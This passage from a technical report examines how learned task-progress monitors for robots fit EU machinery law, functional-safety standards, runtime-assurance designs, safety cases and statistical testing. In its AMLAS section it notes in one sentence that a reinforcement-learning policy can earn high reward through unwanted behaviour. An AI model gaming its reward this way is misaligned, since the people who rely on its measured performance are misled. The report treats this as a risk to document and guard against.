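A manufacturer may still define a new safety function if the risk assessment calls for one, but it must then determine the required level and write the test specification itself. The canteen arm may fall outside ISO 10218, which covers industrial use. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, could be a better starting point, but it would not define a progress function either.

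### Who has to assess the monitor

These standards are voluntary under EU law. A machine that complies with a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. A manufacturer that uses another solution has to demonstrate in the technical file that it meets those requirements.

Most manufacturers assess their own machines. From January 2027, those who sell safety components with self-evolving behaviour must have them assessed by a notified body, meaning an assessor that a member state has authorised. The requirement also applies to machines with such systems built in, but the notified body then assesses only those systems.

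The manufacturer can choose one of three routes. The notified body can examine the design and a representative example, after which the manufacturer checks its own production. Alternatively, the notified body can assess the manufacturer's complete quality system, or it can verify each machine, which makes sense for one-off installations.

The recitals, or opening explanatory paragraphs, of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) give dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for requiring an outside assessor. They also say that a machine needs no second assessment merely because it contains a safety component that a third party has already assessed. A supplier could therefore have a monitor assessed once and sell it to several robot makers. Each robot maker would remain responsible for its whole machine, including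 whether the monitor suits the new arm and camera.

The technical requirements apply whoever does the assessment, and several of them bear directly on learned monitors:

- Faults and errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. A monitor with a known missed-detection rate will certainly make errors, so a designer needs another measure that keeps those errors harmless. The Regulation accepts that the state of the art may make an objective unattainable, but then requires the design to come as close as possible.
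- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard. An online adjustment that sometimes raises the alarm threshold to infinity, as adaptive conformal prediction can, would violate this rule if people depended on the alarm.
- An object held by the machine must not fall. A recovery script that opens the gripper after every alarm needs an exception for a pan of hot water.
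- Restarting after a stop normally takes a deliberate action by a person. The rules allow automatic restarts only if they create no hazard, which a progress alarm cannot establish because it does not detect people.
- The machine must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines that operate with varying autonomy must also record data about safety-related decisions and keep them for one year.

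Retraining can change who is responsible. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover planned software updates, so a scheduled recalibration in each new kitchen can count as part of the original product. But if a canteen operator retrains the monitor in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and this increases a risk so much that the arm needs new guards or protective devices, the operator can take on a manufacturer's legal duties, including a new risk assessment.

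### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether a monitor that stops learning before delivery needs assessment by a notified body. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, counts self-evolving behaviour among the Regulation's central novelties.

The ordinary meaning suggests that a frozen network does not qualify, because its weights stay the same and so it does not evolve. Elsewhere, the binding text refers to the machine's "learning phase" and to the intended evolution of its behaviour over its lifetime, which also suggests change during use. The European Union's recitals exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving".

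But the exemption also requires that the software be programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, and a network that learned its behaviour from examples does not clearly fit that description. The rule's purpose also suggests that a frozen network should not be exempt, since it depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that keeps learning. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* favours this broader reading of the rule, under which a model with fixed parameters may still count as self-evolving if its training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs.

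The official text leaves the status of a frozen network open. Its wording fits the narrow reading better, although the reasons given in the recitals fit the broad one better. Recitals help with interpretation but are not binding, and Intertek's view is not decisive either, because it sells assessments.

The Regulation prescribes self-assessment for machinery outside the listed categories, so a manufacturer cannot choose the stricter procedure to avoid deciding whether its machinery is listed. The manufacturer can still pay for an independent opinion, but that opinion would not replace its own legal assessment.

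Whether a frozen monitor counts as "self-evolving" may matter less if the monitor is sold separately. "Logic units to ensure safety functions" are another listed category, and manufacturers may assess these themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If a frozen monitor counts as a logic unit and no such standard covers learned models, a notified body must assess it even if it is not "self-evolving". A monitor that the arm's manufacturer builds into the arm is not a separate component, so whether it needs a notified body could depend on what "self-evolving" means.

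| Monitor | Assessment |
|---|---|
| **Only saves time** | Part of the machine's ordinary assessment |
| **Safety function, keeps learning in use** | Notified body |
| **Safety function, frozen, built into the arm** | Notified body under the broad reading; otherwise usually self-assessment |
| **Safety function, frozen, sold separately** | Notified body under the broad reading; possibly also under the narrow one |

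### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's AI Act originally applied to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, largely ended this overlap by moving machinery to a list of products to which only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly. These include the rule that determines which systems are high-risk and a new article that lets member states allow tests in real conditions.

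The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

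EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that in principle a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. That simplifies the procedure, but a monitor that enters the market in mid-2027 will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation, while the AI-specific requirements may not apply for another year.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. According to the recitals, the provider determines that purpose, and systems meant only for convenience, automation or better performance do not qualify. The burner monitor would therefore meet the definition, but the bowl monitor would not.

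Labelling a monitor as a convenience does not fully solve the problem, however, because the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property. If the canteen arm has no other gas shut-off, a missed stall is dangerous regardless of how the monitor is marketed.

A safety component is high-risk under this part of the AI Act only if the product also requires third-party assessment. Whether a frozen monitor counts as "self-evolving" is unresolved. If it does not, and nothing else about the machine requires a notified body, the machine would need no third-party assessment and the coming AI requirements would not apply to the monitor.

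### The position in the United States

The United States has no counterpart to the CE marking for machinery. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the national version of ISO 10218, is voluntary, although inspectors and courts can treat it as evidence of good practice. Electrical equipment in workplaces often needs approval from a recognised testing laboratory, but that approval mainly concerns fire and electric shock. No federal rule requires an outside body to assess a learned progress monitor.

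### When cutting the power is not safe

Cutting the power to a conventional machine stops it and leaves it in a safe state. A fixed arm can hold its position with mechanical brakes, but a walking humanoid that lost power would fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues, engineers at Siemens, examined what this means for certification, using a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes between two workstations.

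The cell measured about 3 by 1.5 metres, and a light curtain guarded its open side. If someone stepped through the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a wireless stop command. The robot then had to come to a balanced standstill and stay there until a person reset the system. The robot also had to stop if the wireless connection failed.

Everything up to the outgoing stop command used established safety components, so engineers can calculate its failure rate by the usual methods, though Ding and colleagues have not yet done so for this cell. In the Siemens emergency stop described earlier, two switches with a known failure rate cut the power. On the humanoid, by contrast, an ordinary onboard computer receives the command and a proprietary balancing policy carries it out. Nobody has established a PFH_D for this part. Because the failure rates of all parts have to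 be added, the complete stop function has no PFH_D and no performance level.

The stopping time has a similar weakness. The signal took roughly 0.1 seconds to get from the light curtain to the robot's computer, and the robot then took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, but this uses the measured wireless delay. With the longest delay allowed before the system treats the connection as lost, the worst case is almost 1.3 seconds. At 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed used in the standard for placing light curtains, a person covers about 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2 metres in 1.3. Both distances exceed the shorter side of the cell, even before allowing for the robot walking towards the curtain.

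Ding and colleagues tested loss of the connection in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve trials are too few to rule out a fall in up to about 22% of such stops. Ding and colleagues have not yet published reliability results for people entering while the robot is walking or handling objects.

The legal category of the stop is uncertain too. Under IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, a category 0 stop cuts power at once, a category 1 stop halts the machine under control and then cuts power, and a category 2 stop halts it under control and leaves the power on. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the humanoid's stop to category 1. A robot that needs power to stay upright seems closer to category 2, which the standards do not allow for an emergency stop.

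Braking a walking robot too abruptly can make it fall, so a harder stop is not necessarily safer. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before a safe stop becomes impossible. The monitor could reduce falls, but they point out that its predictions do not provide the failure rate or diagnostic coverage that certification requires.

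The robot also runs a laser-based function that stops it in front of obstacles, but the safety calculation excludes this function because nobody has established its performance level or its independence. A task-progress monitor could likewise run without being counted in the safety calculation. If its alarm made a humanoid stop, the stop would depend on the same uncertified balancing policy, even if the alarm were perfect.

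A dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, is being prepared for industrial mobile robots that have to keep their balance actively, and its committee aims to publish it in 2028. Ding and colleagues also based their analysis on the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, which a 2023 edition has replaced, but a newer edition would not supply the missing failure rate for the balancing policy.

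## How a learned monitor can enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A robot's safety case can be sound even if nobody can assign a performance level to its learned monitor, provided the argument does not depend on the monitor's accuracy. If the argument relies on the monitor for any protection, it needs evidence that the monitor provides that protection, and moving the robot to a different kitchen can invalidate that evidence.

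### How close the AI is to the safety function

The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged. The report gives advice rather than requirements, and it classifies AI in two ways. The first is by usage level, which describes how the AI relates to the safety function. The examples below apply the usage levels to the canteen arm that has to turn off a gas burner.

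| Level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | In the safety system, able to decide automatically | The monitor closes the gas supply when the arm stalls. |
| **A2** | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | The monitor's output feeds the shut-off's diagnostics. |
| **B1** | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Engineers derive the shut-off's trigger rule from the monitor's scores. |
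| **B2** | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | Engineers use the monitor to find stalls in old recordings. |
| **C** | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The monitor calls staff, so the automatic shut-off has to act less often. |
| **D** | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | The monitor writes a maintenance log. |

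The second is the technology class. In class I, developers can build and review the AI with existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap. In class III, no known methods can. Components of one system can fall into different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

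At level D, existing safety methods are enough for any class, because the protection comes from the separation. At the other levels, class II needs additional requirements, and the report identifies no adequate set of requirements for class III. Learning during use is possible only at level D, so an alarm threshold that keeps adapting to feedback would probably be unacceptable at any other level.

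A monitor can belong in level C of TR 5469, rather than level D, even if its designer gives it no protective function. TR 5469's example of level C is a technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. A monitor that only restarts a stalled bowl task can raise that demand, because its alarms set the arm moving, and more movement near people can trigger the arm's protective stop more often.

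The same problem arises in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026). Its learned model forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel, so that operators can act before the automatic emergency shutdown does. The paper assigns the model to level D because the shutdown runs on separate, conventional logic. That separation supports the claim that a wrong forecast cannot block the shutdown. However, the forecasts are meant to make shutdowns rarer, which fits the report's example of level C. The forecaster and the shutdown also use the same sensor readings.

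*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety in standardisation, criticised a draft of the scheme. It objected that the classes depend on whether safety standards cover a technology, not on the technology's own features, and that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is. The published report still defines the classes by the available standards and methods. Placing a monitor in class II therefore means claiming that adequate methods exist for it, which is what the safety case has to prove.

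### The requirements that are still in draft

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, the first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI used to design or check safety functions. Developers are to use this part alongside existing functional safety standards.

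The comment period for a draft of the third part of TS 22440 closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as a committee draft. According to the abstract of a talk hosted by exida, a functional safety company, the work is taking longer than expected, and one question is whether the proposed methods suit the task or crucial ones are still missing. Manufacturers therefore have no finished international requirements for a learned safety function in machinery. Even once published, TS 22440 would not by itself create a presumption of conformity with EU law, because that presumption requires a harmonised European standard.

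### Three roles for the monitor

| Role | What the developer has to show | What present evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| **No safety credit** | Every hazard stays under control even if the monitor never raises an alarm or raises one at the worst moment. | Feasible for a fixed arm with conventional protection |
| **Partial credit** | The monitor catches a stated share of dangerous stalls in time, and does not tend to fail together with the other measure. | At most a small credit in a known workcell |
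| **Sole safety function** | The whole chain from camera to gas valve meets the required level, including the model's errors. | Not feasible |

If the monitor receives no safety credit, its AUROC is irrelevant to the safety case. The developer instead has to show that the recovery is safe, since a false alarm can start it at any time. Every recovery movement has to meet the same speed and force limits as ordinary robot motion, and the developer has to check whether it creates new hazards, such as a closing drawer. The developer can't assume that a walking robot's monitor can take this role, because the robot's safe stop may itself depend on a learned policy.

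Partial credit means that the monitor reduces the number of times another measure has to act. Let $f$ be the rate of stalls that leave the burner on, $m$ the monitor's missed-detection rate, and $q$ the chance that the automatic shut-off fails in a stall that the monitor missed. The burner then stays on at a rate of

$$r = f\,m\,q.$$

Suppose the arm stalls in this way once in 1,000 hours and the shut-off fails in 1% of cases. Without a monitor, the burner stays on $10^{-5}$ times per hour. *RoboMonitor*'s real trials missed 3 of 18 failures, and a monitor with that miss rate would reduce the rate to $1.7\times10^{-6}$ per hour. With a miss rate of 41%, the upper end of the 95% interval, it would be $4.1\times10^{-6}$, so a cautious developer could claim a reduction by a factor of about 2.4. That claim would require a monitor tested on burner stalls, because *RoboMonitor*'s trials involved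 packing reels. If the monitor missed every stall in a new kitchen, it would provide no reduction there.

A risk reduction factor of 2.4 is well below 10, where SIL 1 begins. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, notes that some people would regulate such small risk reductions only lightly, but it still calls for managed requirements, version control and solid proof that the concept works.

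If the monitor were the sole safety function, it would be at level A1, and its errors would count in full. A miss rate of 17% is far too high for this role, and no published test of a progress monitor has shown a rate close to low enough in an unfamiliar kitchen. The developer would also need an accepted method for assuring the network, which TS 22440 does not yet provide.

### A simple layer around the learned parts

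An alternative is to leave the learned parts unverified and limit what they can do. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, verifiable controller stands by. A small decision module switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes the same approach, called runtime assurance, for aircraft functions that are too complex to verify. A verified safety monitor watches the complex function and can switch to a recovery function.

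The safety monitor in a runtime-assurance design checks explicit limits and has to be verifiable. A learned progress monitor is a separate component that belongs with the policy, on the other side of the switch.

Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe, and $\Delta$ the time until the next check. The switch has to act unless every state that the machine could reach within $\Delta$ lies in $R$. For an arm moving at speed $v$ towards a person who approaches at speed $v_h$, the simple controller can be a brake with deceleration $a$. With a reaction time $t$ that includes the wait for the next check, the arm has to start stopping at a distance of at least

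$$d = (v+v_h)\,t + \frac{v_h v}{a} + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The first term covers the reaction time, the second is the distance the person walks while the arm brakes, and the third is the arm's braking distance. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the arm needs about 0.62 metres when moving at 0.25 metres per second and about 2.4 metres when moving at 1 metre per second. A real design adds a margin for measurement error. The formula doesn't include the task or the progress score, so the calculation stays valid whatever the policy, monitor or recovery does.

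TR 5469 suggests related arrangements, which Flehmig and colleagues summarise: a conventional backup that takes over, a supervisor that restricts the AI to safe actions, and several learned models whose outputs go to a vote. The first two can work even if the learned part fails completely, but voting helps only if the models make different mistakes.

### What Safe-ROS verified on a robot

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a safety layer for a small wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Standard navigation software from the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used robotics framework, steers the robot. A separate program reads the laser scanner and requests a stop when anything is within 5 cm. A third program passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but replaces them with zero when it receives a stop request. The demonstration used conventional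 navigation rather than a learned policy, though the design would allow either.

The team proved two properties. A model checker, which explores every possible behaviour of a program, confirmed for the stopping program that

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{too close} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{stopped}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually". A second tool proved, for a simplified model of the program in the middle, that a stop request always leads to a speed command of zero. In the laboratory, the team moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped in all cases. The paper does not give the number of trials.

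The first proof covers less than its formula appears to. "Too close" and "stopped" are entries in the program's memory, and the published code records "stopped" immediately after sending the stop command, so the property could hold even if the brakes had failed. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, and Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their model checker can't handle explicit times. Without braking, a robot moving at half a metre per second would cover the 5 cm in a tenth of a second. A safety case would need measured stopping distances as well as the proof.

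They also acknowledge other limits. The stopping program and the navigation software share a laser scanner and a computer, although a final version should separate them. Nobody has verified the operating system or the software that carries the messages. Stopping also does not necessarily make a robot safe if it is beside a hazard.

A layer like this covers only hazards that can be defined by what its sensors measure. On the canteen arm, it can limit speed, contact force and the distance to a person. A flame sensor would let it detect that the burner is on. But the acceptable force depends on whether the gripper holds a sponge or a knife, and the acceptable tilt depends on whether the pan is full. A designer can always apply the strictest limits, which slows the robot, or restrict what the robot may carry.

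### When the policy and its monitor fail together

Partial credit requires that the monitor does not fail at the same moments as whatever it backs up. Suppose two camera-based detectors each miss 10% of stalls. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1%. Now suppose steam covers the lens in 5% of stalls, so that both miss those, and that they miss the rest independently. Each then misses $0.05/0.95 = 5.3\%$ of the remaining stalls, and both miss

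$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^2 \approx 5.3\%$$

of all stalls, more than five times the figure for independent detectors. Neither detector's own miss rate reveals the difference.

Monitors differ in how much they share with the policy. *RoboMonitor* uses its own model but may receive the same camera images. Detectors that read the policy's activations, such as the one by Podolinsky and colleagues, share the camera and the image encoder. If the encoder misrepresents an image, the policy and the detector can both err.

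This went badly in one aviation study. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the planned operating conditions. A second compared simple image statistics, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third checked whether the network's internal features resembled those from correct detections. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The table converts the results to rates per 1,000 images.

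| Monitor | Wrong detections rejected, of 202 | Correct detections rejected, of 798 |
|---|---|---|
| **Operating conditions** | 46 (23%) | 159 (20%) |
| **Image statistics** | 41 (20%) | 150 (19%) |
| **Internal features** | 40 (20%) | 66 (8%) |
| **All three** | 97 (48%) | 311 (39%) |

Together, the monitors reject 41% of all images and about half of the errors. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would remove 41% of the errors on average, so this result only weakly supports Dario and colleagues' claim that the monitors complement one another. Only the monitor of internal features separated wrong from correct detections reasonably well on these images.

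That monitor failed when the researchers added strong noise. The network was then wrong on 816 of every 1,000 images. The monitor rejected 47 of these (6%), but it also rejected 85 of the 184 images that the network got right (46%). The noise had disturbed the features that both the network and the monitor relied on. The image-statistics monitor rejected every noisy image, which is safe if the aircraft has another way to land but leaves the function unavailable. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

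The study also illustrates a useful idea from guidance by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. A developer first specifies the operating conditions the learned component is designed for, then collects data to match. Conventional sensors can check some of these conditions during use. In a canteen, the system could check the light level, camera position and software version, and stop relying on the monitor when any of them is out of range. Such checks cannot cover everything that matters. The landing monitor had no data on weather, and no sensor in a kitchen measures whether the arm will stall in an unfamiliar way.

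### Building the evidence for a learned component

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Each of its six stages ends in a written argument with its evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages and adapts them to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error.

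| Stage | Output | For the burner monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Scope** | Safety requirements for the component, based on the system and its environment | Detect a stall that leaves the burner on |
| **2. Requirements** | The same requirements as measurable properties of the model | A maximum miss rate and delay for each kind of stall |
| **3. Data** | Data requirements, a justification and separate data sets | Recordings from the right camera, with true stall times |
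| **4. Learning** | The model, a log of design choices and internal test results | A trained network and an alarm threshold |
| **5. Verification** | Results of independent tests | Stalls that a separate team stages |
| **6. Deployment** | Tests in the complete system and a log of errors | Trials with the arm, policy, recovery and gas valve |

If a stage fails, the developer returns to an earlier one. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so applying it will not reveal hazards that the risk assessment missed.

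Stage 3 is difficult for a progress monitor because it requires data that are relevant to the intended use, accurate, balanced and complete. Labels based on elapsed time do not accurately record whether the burner is off, and few data sets contain many stalls. Nobody can show that the recorded stalls include every kind that will occur in another canteen.

Reinforcement learning changes stage 3 most, because the policy generates its own data as it learns. The stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of data sets. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the policy. Requirements apply to sequences of actions, since a single movement is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. The design log must include the reward function, because a policy can earn a high reward through unwanted behaviour. A monitor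 that learns from labelled recordings fits the original AMLAS, but a policy or recovery behaviour learned by trial and error needs the extended version.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle should reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, collide in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

| Test | Trials | Goal reached | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
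|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal** | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| **Independent, random starts** | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| **Independent, starts near the obstacle** | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed with random starts but missed two of its three targets when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. Averaging over ordinary conditions had hidden the failures in difficult ones, so an independent team should choose its own tests.

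The example also shows how a test can check a weaker condition than the requirement states. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the table gives averages, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even when the average is 15.9. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials has a 95% interval from about 57% to 63%, so it does not establish that the true rate is at least 60%. Completing all six stages organises the evidence, but an assessor still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

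### Whether safety functions should contain learned models

Engineers who want to keep learned models out of safety functions have a strong case. A reviewer has no complete specification to check the network against, and an installer can't verify that another kitchen matches the test conditions. Retraining can change the network's behaviour in cases that worked before. A flame sensor or a timer can usually provide the same protection, and engineers understand how those devices fail. Once a safety case gives a monitor credit, the manufacturer also has a reason to leave out a guard, so if the monitor's accuracy was overestimated, the machine can be more dangerous than it would have been without the monitor.

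The opposing case starts from hazards that conventional sensors cannot recognise. A light curtain detects that something has crossed a line, but not that a pan is about to tip or that a cloth covers someone's hand. Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to neural networks for complex vision tasks. According to the mailing-list post on functional safety and AI, engineers may one day have to defend a decision not to use AI that would have prevented an accident. Banning imperfect detectors does not remove the hazards and could leave people with less protection.

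Road-vehicle standards have gone further in accommodating learned components. ISO/PAS 8800 covers "output insufficiencies" of AI as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors (BSI, *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*). A missed stall fits the output insufficiency category well, since the hardware works and the code is correct. The category lets engineers record such errors but doesn't give them a way to show that the errors are rare enough. ISO lists proposals from February 2026 for two further parts of the standard (ISO/IEC/ITU, *ISO IEC ITU coordination*, 2026).

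For progress monitors, the argument against relying on them for safety is stronger. Hazards that simple sensors cannot recognise are a reason to use learned detectors of people, hands and spills, but a progress score detects none of these. Where a stall is dangerous, as with the burner, a simple sensor can usually measure the dangerous condition.

A learned detector can still add protection if it is allowed only to request a lower speed or a stop, and not to raise a limit, release a stop or replace another safety measure. If it then misses a problem, the robot is no less safe than it would be without the detector. Its false alarms still need analysis, because stopping is not always safe.

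### A safety argument for the canteen arm

Suppose the canteen has the automatic gas shut-off described earlier, with a timer and a switch on the burner knob. The manufacturer also wants partial credit for the progress monitor, which closes the same gas valve as soon as it detects a stall. The top claim is that a stalled arm does not leave the burner on long enough to injure anyone. It rests on seven further claims:

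| Claim | Evidence | In a new kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| **1. The hazard list is complete.** | Risk assessment on site | Review |
| **2. The timer, switch and valve close the gas in time and reach the required level.** | Component data, calculation and tests | Holds if the installation is the same |
| **3. The learned parts cannot block or delay the shut-off.** | Separate wiring and tests with deliberate faults | Holds if the installation is the same |
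| **4. Limits on speed, force and distance hold whatever the policy commands.** | Calculation and stopping tests | Check distances and layout |
| **5. The monitor detects at least a stated share of dangerous stalls within a stated time.** | Trials with the complete system | **Breaks** |
| **6. The monitor and the timer do not tend to fail together.** | Analysis of shared sensors, power and valve | Review |
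| **7. Alarms and recoveries create no new hazard.** | Tests with alarms at the worst moments | Review |

A new environment breaks claim 5, because the evidence for it comes from the old kitchen's lighting, objects and mix of stalls. Recalibrating the alarm threshold on successful runs would restore the false-alarm rate but not claim 5. Claim 6 has a weakness in any kitchen, because the monitor and the timer use the same valve. If the valve sticks open, both fail, so the safety case should credit the monitor only with protecting against failures of the timer and the knob switch.

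If the monitor receives no safety credit, the manufacturer deletes claims 5 and 6, and the rest of the argument still supports the top claim as long as the timer is reliable enough by itself. The machine is then much easier to install in a second canteen. If the monitor were the only safety function, claim 2 would apply to the monitor and the valve, and the whole argument would depend on claim 5.

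Updating the monitor also invalidates claim 5, even if the new version scores better on the old tests, because it may miss different stalls. Updating the policy invalidates the claim too, even if the monitor stays the same. The evidence therefore applies only to a particular combination of policy, monitor, threshold, recovery and kitchen. After an update, the developer has to repeat the AMLAS stages, starting with the first one the change affects, and test claim 7 again if the recovery or the timing of alarms has changed. Claims 2 and 3 still hold if the update cannot affect the shut-off's hardware or software.

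UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, adds a requirement to keep checking the safety case with measurements from actual use. One convenient measurement for the canteen arm is the number of stalls the monitor misses. If the timer closes the gas after a stall and no alarm came first, the monitor has missed that stall, and the system can record the miss without anyone having been exposed to a burner left on. A machine that relied on the monitor alone would have no such record, and the first sign of a missed stall could be a burner left on.

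## How to test a monitor for a new environment and how much testing is enough

A safety case that relies on a monitor needs a detection rate that holds in the kitchen where the robot will work. A test done elsewhere can support that rate only if the developer designed the test for that purpose, starting by choosing which data to keep out of training.

### What to hold out

| Held out | What the test still shares with training | Claim it can support |
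|---|---|---|
| **Frames** | The same rollouts | None about new rollouts |
| **Episodes** | Objects, tasks and kitchen | New attempts in this kitchen with these objects |
| **Objects** | Tasks and kitchen | Other objects of the same sort in this kitchen |
| **Tasks** | Robot, camera and kitchen | Other tasks of the same sort in this kitchen |
| **Sites** | Robot and camera model | Another kitchen of the same sort |

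Holding out individual frames inflates a monitor's test score the most. Two images taken a twentieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a network that has memorised one will usually score the other correctly. Holding out whole episodes is better, but only if the episodes differ. Mahato and Ren point out that, in their own test, keeping each episode on one side of the split does not help if a second run recreates the same episode from the same start state.

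The number of objects tested limits the evidence for a claim about new objects, however many trials each one gets. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, found 40 that gave the number of unseen objects in their tests, and half of those used ten or fewer. If a monitor works with all the objects in a ten-object test, it could still fail with as many as 26% of similar objects, at 95% confidence.

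A new site changes the light, the camera's position, the objects and the staff's habits all at once, and only a test at sites that supplied no training data covers that combination. The developer also needs data separate from the test data to choose between versions of the monitor and set its threshold. If the developer instead tries five versions at the test sites and reports the best one, those sites have helped select the monitor and no longer provide an independent test.

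### A protocol for held-out tests

Mahato and Ren set out the test that their own data could not provide. Most of it would suit any monitor:

- Fix the tasks and the definition of a timely warning before the test. They had fitted their probe to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure but tested it on the last 15.
- Use start states that played no part in fitting, and test new random seeds, new tasks and new image changes separately. The results then show which kind of change causes a loss.
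- Have people check the failure times. The simulator recorded a stall when the distance to the target had shrunk by less than 0.015 units over 25 steps, and deleted that record if the episode later succeeded. A label could therefore depend on events after the moment it described.
- Choose the strength of each image change on calibration data, so that the test contains both successes and failures.
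- Calculate uncertainty by resampling whole episodes. This method, the bootstrap, draws episodes at random with replacement, recalculates the result many times and reports the range of the middle 95%. Resampling single steps would give a range that is too narrow, because neighbouring steps are so similar.

For a claim about new kitchens, the developer should hold out whole kitchens and resample those instead of episodes.

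### Alarms per hour, lead time and kinds of failure

The burden of false alarms on staff depends on how many times they are interrupted. If an arm makes 30 successful attempts an hour and the monitor interrupts 5% of them, staff get 12 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. The share of time under alarm can be low even when interruptions are frequent. In Mahato and Ren's runs with unaltered images, warnings were active for only 2.63% of steps, yet an average episode contained 3.32 separate warnings. If an episode lasted 30 seconds, that would be about 400 warnings an hour.

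Lead time is the time between the alarm and the failure, but it is more useful to measure whether the alarm leaves enough time for the response. Suppose the canteen's gas has to be off within ten seconds of a stall and the valve takes two seconds to close. An alarm nine seconds after the stall counts as a miss because the valve would close a second too late. Recording a failure later than it happened makes the lead time look longer than it was.

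Results also need a breakdown by kind of failure, which leaves few examples of each. Suppose a test contains 18 failures, six each of stalls, dropped objects and wrong objects. If the monitor catches all six stalls, the result supports only the conclusion that it detects at least 61% of stalls (95% confidence).

### What small counts can show

In the real trials of *RoboMonitor*, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, or 83%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 59% to 96%. The lower limit is the rate at which 15 or more detections would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which 15 or fewer would have that chance.

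A common alternative is the Wilson interval. For $s$ detections among $n$ failures and $z = 1.96$, it is centred slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate:

$$\frac{s + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{s(n-s)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

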